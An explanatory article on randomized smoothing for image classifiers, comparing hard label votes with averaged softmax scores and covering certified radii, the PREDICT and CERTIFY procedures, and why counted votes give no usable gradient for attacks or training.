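# Hard votes and averaged softmax scores in smoothed classifiers: gradients, certificates and accuracy

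## What a smoothed classifier does

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier, usually one that labels images, against deliberate tampering with its inputs. A smoothed classifier runs an ordinary neural network, the base classifier, on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and combines the results into one label. Unlike most defences, smoothing comes with a proof. For a given image, one can compute a distance within which no change to the image alters the label, apart from a small, known chance that the computation is wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, supplied the form of that proof and the sampling procedures that later papers start from.

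### Scores, labels and attacks

A base classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and produces one number per class. These raw numbers are the logits, and they can be of any size and either sign. Softmax turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. If z_c is the logit of class c, its score is

F_c(x) = exp(β z_c) / Σ_j exp(β z_j)

where β, the inverse temperature, is 1 in ordinary use. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising β to 5 pushes the top score above 0.99, so a larger β makes the scores more one-sided without changing their order. The last step is arg max, which returns the class with the largest score and throws the rest away. F(x) stands for the whole vector of scores and f(x) for the single label. A network that scores "cat" at 0.51 and one that scores it at 0.99 give the same f(x).

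An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier's label changes. For smoothing with Gaussian noise, the natural measure of the alteration's size is the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Radii here are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that, in the usual 255 brightness levels, an l2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

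Attackers who know the network's weights usually find such changes with gradients, and the standard method is projected gradient descent. Starting from the original image, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (a number that is large when the correct class has a low score) with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the image beyond the allowed distance, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

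### Smoothing, step by step

Given a photograph x of a cat, a smoothed classifier runs a base classifier on many noisy copies of it. To make each copy, x + δ, it adds a new random number to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ, the noise level. If the base classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies "cat", 60 "fox" and 40 "dog", the smoothed classifier returns "cat".

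That is a hard vote: each copy contributes one label and nothing else (one could average the softmax scores instead). In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = arg max_c p_c(x), with p_c(x) = P(f(x + δ) = c)

and p_c(x) is the vote share of class c, the probability that a noisy copy of x receives that label. A thousand draws only estimate it. The definition refers to the exact probability, which matters later on.

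Smoothing helps because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of around 194, while the attacks have lengths near 1. The attacker shifts the centre of a very wide cloud of noisy points by a tiny amount, so the share of the cloud that falls in each class can change only a little. The base classifier remains as fragile as before. According to *Lecture 14* (2019), a set of course notes on certified defences, the main difference from earlier methods is that smoothing changes the classifier and certifies the changed one, whereas earlier methods certify the original network and depend heavily on its internal structure.

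The base classifier must be accurate on noisy images, and a network trained only on clean images generally isn't. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) tried adding noise only at test time, before every convolution layer, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Accuracy fell to about 20% without any attack. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images with the same σ they use for prediction. Certified results were worse whenever the training noise differed from the prediction noise, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

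### The certified radius

Call the class with the largest vote share A, its share p_A, and the share of the runner-up p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every image closer to x, in l2 norm, than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, maps a probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. In the formula, Φ⁻¹ converts a vote share into a distance in standard deviations, and σ converts that distance into pixel units.

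With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 of the 255 levels, or a thousand values by about 5 each, without changing the label. If two classes split the remaining tenth evenly, p_B is 0.05 and R rises to about 0.73.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed change v to x, and we know only that f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Among the classifiers that fit this description, the worst is the one that loses the most votes for A when the copies move by v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical hypothesis testing, its region for A ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to v. Moving the copies towards that boundary lowers A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ), where ‖v‖ is the length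 of v. The same argument caps the runner-up's share at Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.4 could lower A's share from 0.9 to about 0.68 and raise the runner-up's to about 0.32. The two worst-case shares are equal when ‖v‖ = R.

This argument holds for any function f, so it applies to networks too large for other certification methods. R is the largest radius that the two shares alone can guarantee, because for any v longer than R, some base classifier has exactly those shares at x but a different smoothed label at x + v. A particular network may still be far more robust than R suggests. For example, an appendix to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* constructs a base classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere, even though the radius certified by the formula can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

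### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues built two procedures that use a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over a finite number of random draws.

PREDICT returns only a label. It draws n noisy copies of the input, counts the labels they receive, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as uneven as the one between the two largest counts. If the p-value is at most a chosen failure rate α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With n = 100, α = 0.001 and only two classes receiving votes, a split of 67 to 33 is enough and 66 to 34 is not. The chance that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

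Abstention reduces accuracy less than its frequency suggests. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over that range, because g misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained.

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. With the usual settings it goes like this:

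1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on the candidate's vote share that holds with probability at least 99.9% (a failure rate of 0.001).
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). If not, abstain.

Step 2 uses separate draws because the class that leads a small sample often does so partly by luck, so reusing that sample would overstate the class's share. The radius in step 4 comes from the earlier formula, with p_B set to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. This makes the radius smaller than necessary when several classes share the losing votes, but Cohen and colleagues found that a single runner-up typically takes most of them.

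The large second sample increases the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 certify a radius of about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64, while 90 out of 100 would certify only about 0.38. Even 100,000 unanimous votes can't certify more than about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can't show that the true vote share is exactly 1. The large sample also makes certification slow. On one graphics card, certifying an ImageNet image took 110 seconds and a CIFAR-10 image 15 seconds, while an ImageNet prediction with 100 draws took 0.15 seconds. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) also measured a linear increase in time with the number of noisy copies, and trained a second network to predict the vote counts instead.

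The guarantee applies to g, the ideal classifier with exact vote shares, and PREDICT only approximates g. An attacker just inside the certified radius may be able to push A's share down to barely above one half. g still returns A there, but PREDICT will abstain most of the time.

### What σ trades

σ multiplies the radius, so more noise looks like more robustness. It also hides the picture. The base classifier then makes more mistakes and the vote shares that go into the formula shrink, which is why Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, remarked that the best σ is not obvious.

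Results on CIFAR-10 from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* show the trade-off. Each entry is the certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the percentage of test images that CERTIFY labelled correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
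| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The column for r = 0 shows plain accuracy, which is by far the highest with the lightest noise. At r = 1.5 the heaviest noise does best, but its certified accuracy is only 14%. The zeros come from the 3.8σ ceiling. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95, however easy it is to classify.

Noise that makes a small image unreadable can leave a larger version readable, because neighbouring pixels in a large image repeat much of the same information. If the width and height double and the base classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels, σ can double without changing the vote shares, which doubles the certified radius.

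### Where the method came from

Both ways of combining noisy copies are older than the proofs. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each adversarial digit they tested and found that the network still gave most of those points the original, correct label. They turned this into a defence by taking a majority vote over random points in the cube. Strong attacks that had always succeeded against the bare network now succeeded less than 20% of the time on handwritten digits and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. But attackers who doubled the size of their changes raised their success rate on the digits to 64%, and the method could not rule out a better attack. A few months later, Liu and colleagues added up softmax scores over about ten noisy passes. This worked well against the attacks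 of the time but also had no guarantee.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the output. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its classifier picks the class with the highest expected softmax score, which it estimates by averaging over repeated draws of noise. If that score leads the others by a wide enough margin, differential privacy guarantees that a small change to the image cannot change the predicted class. The method was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet, though the certified radii were small, with about 60% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.1.

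Li and colleagues then counted labels instead of averaging scores, and got larger radii by using the Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues also counted labels, but replaced the inequality with the exact worst case. For the same vote shares, their radius is much larger than the one from differential privacy and moderately larger than Li's.

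## Counting labels and averaging scores

A network computes a full set of scores for every noisy copy, and a smoothed classifier can use those scores or look only at the top label. For an image x and a class c, the two options rest on two quantities:

p_c(x) = P(f(x + δ) = c)

G_c(x) = E[F_c(x + δ)]

E is the average over draws of the noise δ, p_c is the vote share of class c, and G_c is its mean score. A hard vote returns arg max_c p_c(x), and a soft average returns arg max_c G_c(x). The vote shares and the mean scores each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the classes. A Monte Carlo estimate of either one takes the same passes through the network, so both rules need the same compute per noisy copy.

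A vote is also an average, taken over one-hot vectors instead of scores. Each copy's vector has a 1 for its top class and a 0 everywhere else, so the average is the list of vote shares. Salman, Yang and colleagues write the vote this way in an appendix to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Delattre, Araujo and colleagues put both rules into one formula, E[s(z(x + δ))], in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023). Here z is the vector of logits and s is any map that turns logits into non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The formula gives the soft average if s is softmax and the vote if s is "hardmax", the one-hot map. Softmax approaches hardmax as β grows. The 2023 paper also proposes a map of its own.

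### Names for the two rules

The vote and the average have no standard names. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, call them hard smoothing and soft smoothing. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, a paper on training smoothed classifiers, call them Hard-RS and Soft-RS, where RS stands for randomized smoothing. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, use "multinomial expectation" for the vote and "softmax expectation" for the average. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish the discrete case, hardmax, from the continuous case, which includes softmax.

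The word "hard" changes meaning between papers. In the 2025 paper, a "hard smoothed classifier" is any classifier that returns the arg max of the averaged output, even if that output is an average of softmax scores. "Hard" there describes the step after averaging, whereas in "hard smoothing" it describes the step applied to each copy before averaging.

The papers also disagree about what the soft average is for. Salman and colleagues use it as a stand-in for the vote when they construct attacks, then certify the vote. Zhai and colleagues use it both as an approximation to the vote and as a classifier with its own guarantee. Kaur and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no paper had yet studied soft smoothing as a certified defence. This seems to be an oversight, since the certified defence from Lecuyer and colleagues already used a soft average. Cullen and colleagues complain that earlier work treated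 the two expectations as broadly interchangeable, when an example with ten noisy copies is enough to show that they aren't.

### Ten copies, two answers

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and ten noisy copies with these scores:

| Number of copies | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | B |

The hard vote is 6 to 4 for A. The mean score of A is (6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.05)/10 = 0.35, which leaves 0.65 for B, so the soft average returns B.

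A hard vote ignores the margin on each copy. If the six copies labeled A had each scored A at 0.99, the count would still be 6 to 4, but the mean score of A would be 0.61. Soft averaging includes the margins but keeps only one total per class, so different sets of scores can give the same result. Ten copies that all score A at 0.35 have the same mean as the ten in the table, but a hard vote over them goes to B by 10 to 0.

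Unlike the vote, the soft average also depends on how one-sided the scores are overall. Raising β from 1 to 10 changes no copy's label, but it raises the mean score of A from 0.35 to 0.53, and the two rules now agree on A. A full definition of a soft average must therefore include the value of β.

The example doesn't show which label is right. If the network's scores on noisy images track its chance of being correct, then four near-certain copies are better evidence than six with scores near one half. But a vote limits the effect of errors if the network is sometimes confidently wrong on an unlucky draw of noise, because no copy can count for more than one vote.

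The two rules must agree if every copy receives the label A, because A then has the highest score on every copy and therefore the highest mean. With two classes, they also agree if the top score is the same on every copy, because the mean scores are then the vote shares pulled towards one half. The rules can therefore disagree on two classes only if the average top score is higher for the copies given one label than for the copies given the other.

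A high mean score is enough to settle the vote as well. On a copy where A doesn't come first, A's score is at most 1/2, since the winner's score is at least as large and the two can't sum to more than 1. On the other copies A's score is at most 1. Therefore

G_A ≤ p_A + (1 − p_A)/2 = (1 + p_A)/2

and p_A is at least 2G_A − 1. A mean score above 0.75 implies that A has more than half of the votes, however many classes there are.

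The reverse fails for every vote share below 1. If 99 of 100 copies score A at 0.501 and the last scores it at 0, the mean score of A is about 0.496. With two classes, the soft average then returns B, even though A wins the vote 99 to 1. The example is contrived, since a network that undecided on almost every copy would be a poor classifier, but it shows that the vote share alone constrains the soft average less than one might expect.

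### A soft average as a vote with random labels

The two rules are closer in theory than the example suggests, because every soft average is also a hard vote with a different base classifier.

Take the same network and build a new base classifier f* that chooses its label by lottery. Given any image u, f* computes the softmax scores F(u) and then draws a label at random, with probability F_c(u) of drawing class c. On a copy with scores 0.55 and 0.45, it answers A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. It makes a fresh draw for each copy, independent of the noise. The vote share of class c under f* is then

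P(f*(x + δ) = c) = E[P(f*(x + δ) = c | δ)] = E[F_c(x + δ)] = G_c(x)

The first step conditions on the noise δ and averages over it. The second uses the definition of f*, which returns c with probability F_c(x + δ) for a given δ. The last is the definition of the mean score. The vote shares of f* therefore equal the mean scores of the original network, so a hard vote over f* returns the same label as a soft average over F.

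In the ten-copy example, f* casts on average 6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.05 = 3.5 votes for A and 6.5 for B. Any single run will give a different count, perhaps 5 to 5, because f* adds its own randomness to that of the noise. The identity holds for the exact vote shares, not for the count in one run.

The theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* allows the base classifier to be "any deterministic or random function", so it applies to f*, which is random. Smoothing f* gives the same label as the soft average. The guarantee for votes therefore also holds for soft averages, with mean scores replacing vote shares in the formula for the certified radius.

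Kaur et al. and Zhai et al. reach the same conclusion using a lemma from Salman et al. about smoothing any function whose values lie between 0 and 1. The lemma covers both softmax scores and the 0/1 function that indicates whether f returns class c, so the original theorem is a special case of it. The lottery argument is shorter for anyone who already accepts the theorem, and it shows why the formula doesn't change.

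Li and colleagues' guarantee based on the Rényi divergence also seems to apply to softmax expectations, although Cullen and colleagues state that it does not. The guarantee relies on the fact that processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them, and this remains true if the processing includes a random step. The argument should therefore cover f* and, through the identity, the soft average.

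### Which rule is noisier

Since f* draws its labels at random and a soft average uses the scores directly, the soft average avoids one source of noise. How much it saves follows from a short calculation. Let S be the score of one class on a random noisy copy, and let μ be its mean. S lies between 0 and 1, so S² is never larger than S, and

Var(S) = E[S²] − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The right-hand side is the variance of a 0/1 vote that equals 1 with probability μ. A score therefore has at most the variance of a vote with the same mean, and the two variances are equal only if the score is always 0 or 1. Their difference is E[S(1 − S)], the average variance that the lottery adds per copy.

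If 60% of noisy copies look like the first row of the table and 40% look like the second, A's score has mean 0.35 and variance 0.06. A vote with mean 0.35 has variance 0.2275, nearly four times as much. Averaging over n independent copies divides the variance by n, so estimating G_A to a given precision takes about a quarter as many copies with the scores as with the random labels.

Soft averages can be noisier than hard votes. The inequality compares a score with a vote of the same mean, but the vote people actually take, over f rather than f*, usually has a different mean. Suppose the network labels every noisy copy A, scoring half of them at 0.51 and half at 0.99. The vote share is 1 for any number of copies, so its variance is zero. The score has mean 0.75 and variance 0.0576, so its sample average fluctuates. Something like this can happen on easy images, where nearly all copies get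 the same label but their scores vary. With a vote share of 0.99, the variance of a vote is only 0.0099.

A lower variance can also fail to reduce the number of copies needed to identify the leading class. Suppose there are two classes, and on every copy the classifier gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other. A's score is then 0.1 plus 0.8 times its vote. Compared with counting votes, averaging scores shrinks both the standard deviation and the gap between the classes by a fifth, so the number of copies needed stays the same.

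The number of copies needed to choose a label with a given level of confidence depends on the difference between the two classes on each copy. It grows with the square of the ratio of that difference's standard deviation to its mean. In the 60/40 population above, A leads the vote by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. B leads the softmax scores by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. The vote therefore needs nine times as many copies to select A as the soft average needs to select B with the same confidence.

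The variance bound μ(1 − μ) uses only the range of the score. Delattre et al. (2023) use a second bound that depends on how steeply the score changes with the image. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, if a score changes by at most L per unit of l2 distance, its variance under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is at most σ²L². With σ = 0.25 and L = 0.8, this bound is 0.04, while the first bound is 0.25 for a score with mean 0.5. A vote has no finite L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two labels.

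A network whose scores change slowly around x gives a more precise soft average for the same number of copies. However, computing L exactly is NP-hard for common networks, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected, and the variance bound based on L can be far above the real variance. The 2023 paper therefore measures the variance of the scores on the sampled copies.

### Averaging logits

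A third rule skips softmax and returns arg max_c E[z_c(x + δ)], the class with the highest mean logit. It can look like a minor variant of the soft average, but it treats extreme copies very differently. With β = 1, the logarithm of a softmax score is

log F_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the last term is the same for every class on a given copy. The class with the highest mean logit is therefore the class with the highest mean log score. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, one copy that all but rules out a class can outweigh many that mildly favour it.

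For example, let nine copies have logits of 2 for A and 0 for B, and let the tenth have 0 for A and 30 for B. The vote is 9 to 1 for A. The soft average also returns A, with a mean score of 0.79. The mean logits are 1.8 for A and 3.0 for B, so logit averaging returns B because of a single copy.

The guarantee that covers votes and soft averages doesn't cover averaged logits. The lemma from Salman and colleagues requires values between 0 and 1, and the lottery argument requires probabilities from which to draw a label, but a logit can be 30. No other theorem could derive a radius from mean logits alone, because they don't contain the necessary information.

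Suppose the gap between the logits of A and B is a linear function of the image. Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves a linear function unchanged, so the distance to the nearest label flip is the gap divided by the slope. With a mean gap of 5, that distance is 5 if the slope is 1 and 0.01 if the slope is 500.

A known limit on the slope would fix this. Delattre and colleagues (2023) recall an older certificate that uses such a limit. It divides the gap between the top two outputs by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its outputs can change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that most papers on smoothing assume that the scores are non-negative and sum to 1. This assumption avoids the problem and simplifies the analysis, and the overview calls it realistic.

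The theorem still applies when logits are averaged inside the base classifier f, because it assumes nothing about how f computes a label. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses an ensemble of networks as f. In the paper, "soft-voting" means averaging the networks' logits, and "soft-voting after softmax" means averaging their softmax scores. The two gave nearly the same results, and the paper chose logits because averaging them is conceptually simpler. This average runs over the networks, not over noisy copies of the input, so a vote over the copies can still be certified.

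Earlier work had found that changing an image step by step to raise a class's score produces something like a noisier version of the original with an ordinary network, but a picture that resembles the class with a network trained on adversarial examples. Kaur and colleagues did not need a certificate; they averaged logits over noisy copies to find out whether smoothed networks also produce pictures that resemble the class.

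They took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, and set σ to 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they searched for the image within an l2 distance of 40 that had the highest mean logit for a chosen target class. That distance is far larger than certified radii, which are mostly near 1, because they wanted to change the picture visibly. At each of 300 steps of projected gradient descent, they drew 20 noise vectors and averaged the gradient of the target's logit over the 20 noisy copies.

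The resulting images took on coherent features of the target class. Kaur and colleagues also generated images by starting from a random sample of a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of the class. These also resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

They compared this with the more obvious choice of raising the target's mean softmax score by minimising its negative logarithm (the cross-entropy loss). The images from mean logits seemed to resemble the target class better. One possible reason is that a softmax score has little room to grow once it is near 1, while a logit can keep rising, so the search continues to add features after that point. The images were compared by eye on a small set of examples, so the comparison doesn't show which rule classifies better.

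The noise level affected the pictures more visibly than the number of draws. With σ = 1.0 the search tended to produce a single instance of the target, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the target across the image. Using more than 20 draws per step made little difference. With only one draw the pictures looked less developed, and a terrier had fewer ears.

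## Why counted votes give no usable gradient

Ordinary attacks use the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, and ordinary training uses its gradient with respect to the weights. A hard vote gives no usable gradient for either. Salman and colleagues describe attacking the vote directly as "a somewhat ill-behaved problem because of the argmax". But a hard vote contains two arg max steps, and only one of them is difficult to remove.

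### The inner and the outer arg max

The inner arg max turns each noisy copy's scores into a label, and the outer arg max turns the vote totals into the final label.

If an attacker's small change to a photograph lowers the votes for "cat" from 900 to 870 out of 1,000, the outer arg max still returns "cat". A loss computed from the final label therefore stays the same, although the attacker has made progress. Computing the loss from the vote totals solves this, because the negative logarithm of the vote share for "cat" rises from 0.105 to 0.139.

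A loss on the vote totals still includes the inner arg max. If a change lowers one copy's score for "cat" from 0.99 to 0.90, that copy still casts one full vote for "cat". The totals change only when a copy's label changes, and then by a whole vote. Removing the inner arg max requires each copy to contribute something other than a vote, such as its softmax scores. That alone isn't enough, because the arg max of the averaged scores is still just a label.

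### A smooth share and a stepwise count

It would be easy to conclude that a vote share has no useful gradient. In fact the exact vote share has a gradient everywhere, whatever the base classifier. Written as an integral over all possible noisy images t, it is

p_c(x) = ∫ 1[f(t) = c] q(t − x) dt

where 1[f(t) = c] is 1 if the base classifier gives t the label c and 0 otherwise, and q is the density of the Gaussian noise. The image x appears only inside q, which is smooth. When x moves, the classifier's regions stay where they are and the weights on them shift gradually. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution with a Gaussian. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the result has derivatives of every order, and that its Taylor series around any one point reproduces the function everywhere.

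The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the integral with a count over m noise vectors:

p̂_c(x) = (1/m) Σ_i 1[f(x + δ_i) = c]

Here x appears inside f, so with the noise draws held fixed, each term is a step function of x. It equals 0 or 1 and changes only where its noisy copy of x crosses a boundary between labels. The gradient of the sum is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the crossings. Projected gradient descent stays where it started, and its failure to find an adversarial example is not evidence that the classifier is robust. Drawing more copies improves the estimate of the vote share, but the gradient of that estimate is still zero almost everywhere.

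A one-dimensional example shows the size of the gap. Let f(x) be 1 for x above 0 and 0 otherwise, with σ = 0.5 and x = 0.3. A noisy copy of x receives label 1 if its noise is above −0.3, so the exact vote share is Φ(0.6) = 0.726, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The slope of the vote share with respect to x is φ(0.6)/0.5 = 0.666, where φ is the derivative of Φ.

If we draw 1,000 noise values and keep them fixed as x changes, the vote share becomes a step function. Each step is 0.001 high, and near x = 0.3 the steps are about 0.0015 apart. Over many steps, the vote share rises at the right rate, but it is constant between steps, so its derivative at x = 0.3 is zero.

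### Where the slope goes

For well-behaved functions, the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives. The two differ for the step function, where the derivative of the average is 0.666 but the average of the derivatives is 0.

When x increases by a small amount h, each copy has a probability of about 0.666h of flipping from label 0 to label 1. A copy that flips rises at a rate of 1/h, so the mean rate is 0.666h × 1/h, or about 0.666, however small h is. But any single copy that isn't exactly on the boundary doesn't flip when h is small enough, so its derivative is zero. Differentiating copy by copy therefore misses the flips, which account for the whole slope.

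Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes it valid to swap the derivative and the average, but the resulting estimate is still not useful. Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line over a width of 0.0001. Its slope on the ramp is 10,000, and the average slope over all possible copies is again 0.666. But with 1,000 copies, there is only about a 6% chance that any land on the ramp, so the estimated slope is usually 0 and occasionally 10 or more. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a general version of this example in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*. They conclude that the number of copies needed for a reliable estimate grows at least in proportion to the steepest slope of the base classifier. For an unrestricted deep network, the known upper bounds on that slope are typically very large.

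The smoothness of the exact share depends on the kind of noise. If the noise in the one-dimensional example were uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the exact share would be a ramp with a corner at each end. *RS-Del* (2023) describes a smoothing method for sequences in which the noise deletes random elements of the input. The attacks it adapts search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent those elements in a network. A finite sequence allows only finitely many deletions, so even the exact vote share is a sum of steps as a function of the embeddings. For this reason, the paper's appendix on attacks replaces the counted labels with soft outputs.

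### The same obstacle in training

Training needs the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a network by directly enlarging its certified radius, which is a function of the vote shares. They point out that the exact share is differentiable, but its Monte Carlo estimate, a sum of functions that are 0 or 1, is not, so they computed the radius from softmax scores instead.

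The exact vote share is smooth in the input x for every base classifier because the noise is added to x. No noise is added to the weights, so the share may not be smooth in them. For example, a network could ignore its input and return label A whenever its only weight, a bias, is positive. Its vote share for A would jump from 0 to 1 as the bias crosses zero, however much noise is added to the image. In ordinary networks, the boundaries between labels usually move gradually as the weights change, so the exact share changes gradually too.

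In *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) give a different reason to avoid counts in training. They add a loss term that depends on the vote share of the strongest wrong class. The count gives an unbiased estimate of that share, meaning it is right on average. But compute limits training to a few copies per image, and they call the count "problematic both statistically and numerically" with so few, especially when there are many classes. With eight copies and 1,000 classes, at least 992 classes receive no votes. If all eight copies vote for the correct class, the strongest wrong class has an estimated share of zero, and the cross-entropy loss takes the logarithm of that zero. Averaging softmax scores instead avoids these zeros.

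### Subtracting one count from another

An attacker who can't differentiate the vote count might instead measure it at two nearby points and divide the difference by the distance between them. This finite difference is a standard substitute for a gradient and estimates the slope of the exact vote share, but sampling noise in the counts makes the estimate unreliable.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the exact share rises by 0.0066 between x = 0.3 and x = 0.31. With 1,000 fresh copies at each point, each counted share has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.020, three times the change to be measured. After division by 0.01, the estimated slope is 0.66 give or take 2.0. Reducing the error to a tenth of the slope would take about 900,000 copies at each point.

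A smaller step makes the gradient estimate noisier, because the sampling noise stays the same size while the divisor shrinks. An appendix to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) derives the same effect for a model that answers each query with one of two similar functions, chosen at random. The finite difference then contains an extra term, the gap between the two functions divided by the step. This term averages to zero over many queries, but in any single query it can outweigh the real slope.

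Longer steps reduce the noise but introduce a systematic error. With a step of 0.5, the fluctuation falls to about 0.03, but the expected estimate is 0.44 instead of 0.666, because the vote share flattens as it approaches 1.

An attacker who controls the noise draws can do better by reusing the same noise at both points. Most copies then receive the same label at both points and cancel, so only those whose label changes contribute to the estimate, about seven in a thousand for a step of 0.01. The error of the estimated slope falls from 2.0 to about 0.26, but this is still 40% of the true value, and the error grows again as the step shrinks because fewer labels change.

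The attacker also needs a separate measurement for each pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). With σ = 0.5, the gradient of a vote share has a length of at most about 0.8, or 0.014 per pixel value if spread evenly over the image. If the attacker uses fresh copies and a very long step, half the full range of brightness, each measurement takes nearly 10,000 copies just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. The whole gradient would take about 30 million copies.

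### A gradient from the noise vectors

There is a way to estimate the slope of the exact share from hard labels without comparing nearby points. It uses the integral above, in which x appears only in the density of the noise. Differentiating the density instead of the classifier gives

∇q(t − x) = q(t − x) · (t − x)/σ²

and since t − x is the noise δ, the integral becomes an average over noisy copies:

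∇p_c(x) = E[(δ/σ²) · 1[f(x + δ) = c]]

This is Stein's lemma. *Lecture 14* proves it for any measurable function, and so for any classifier used in practice. The calculation doesn't use the base classifier's derivative, so the lemma holds even where that derivative is zero or doesn't exist.

The corresponding sample average is

(1/m) Σ_i (δ_i/σ²) · 1[f(x + δ_i) = c]

Statisticians call this a score-function estimator, where "score" means the derivative of a log density, not a softmax score. The expected value of each term is the true gradient, so the average is unbiased for any number of copies.

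The estimator adds up the noise vectors of all copies that voted for class c. If noise in some direction makes that vote more likely, the sum points in that direction. In the one-dimensional example, the copies with label 1 have an average noise of about +0.23, because copies with strongly negative noise do not get that label. Multiplying this average by their share, 0.726, and dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives the slope, about 0.67. With 1,000 copies, the estimator's error is about 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the finite difference with fresh draws.

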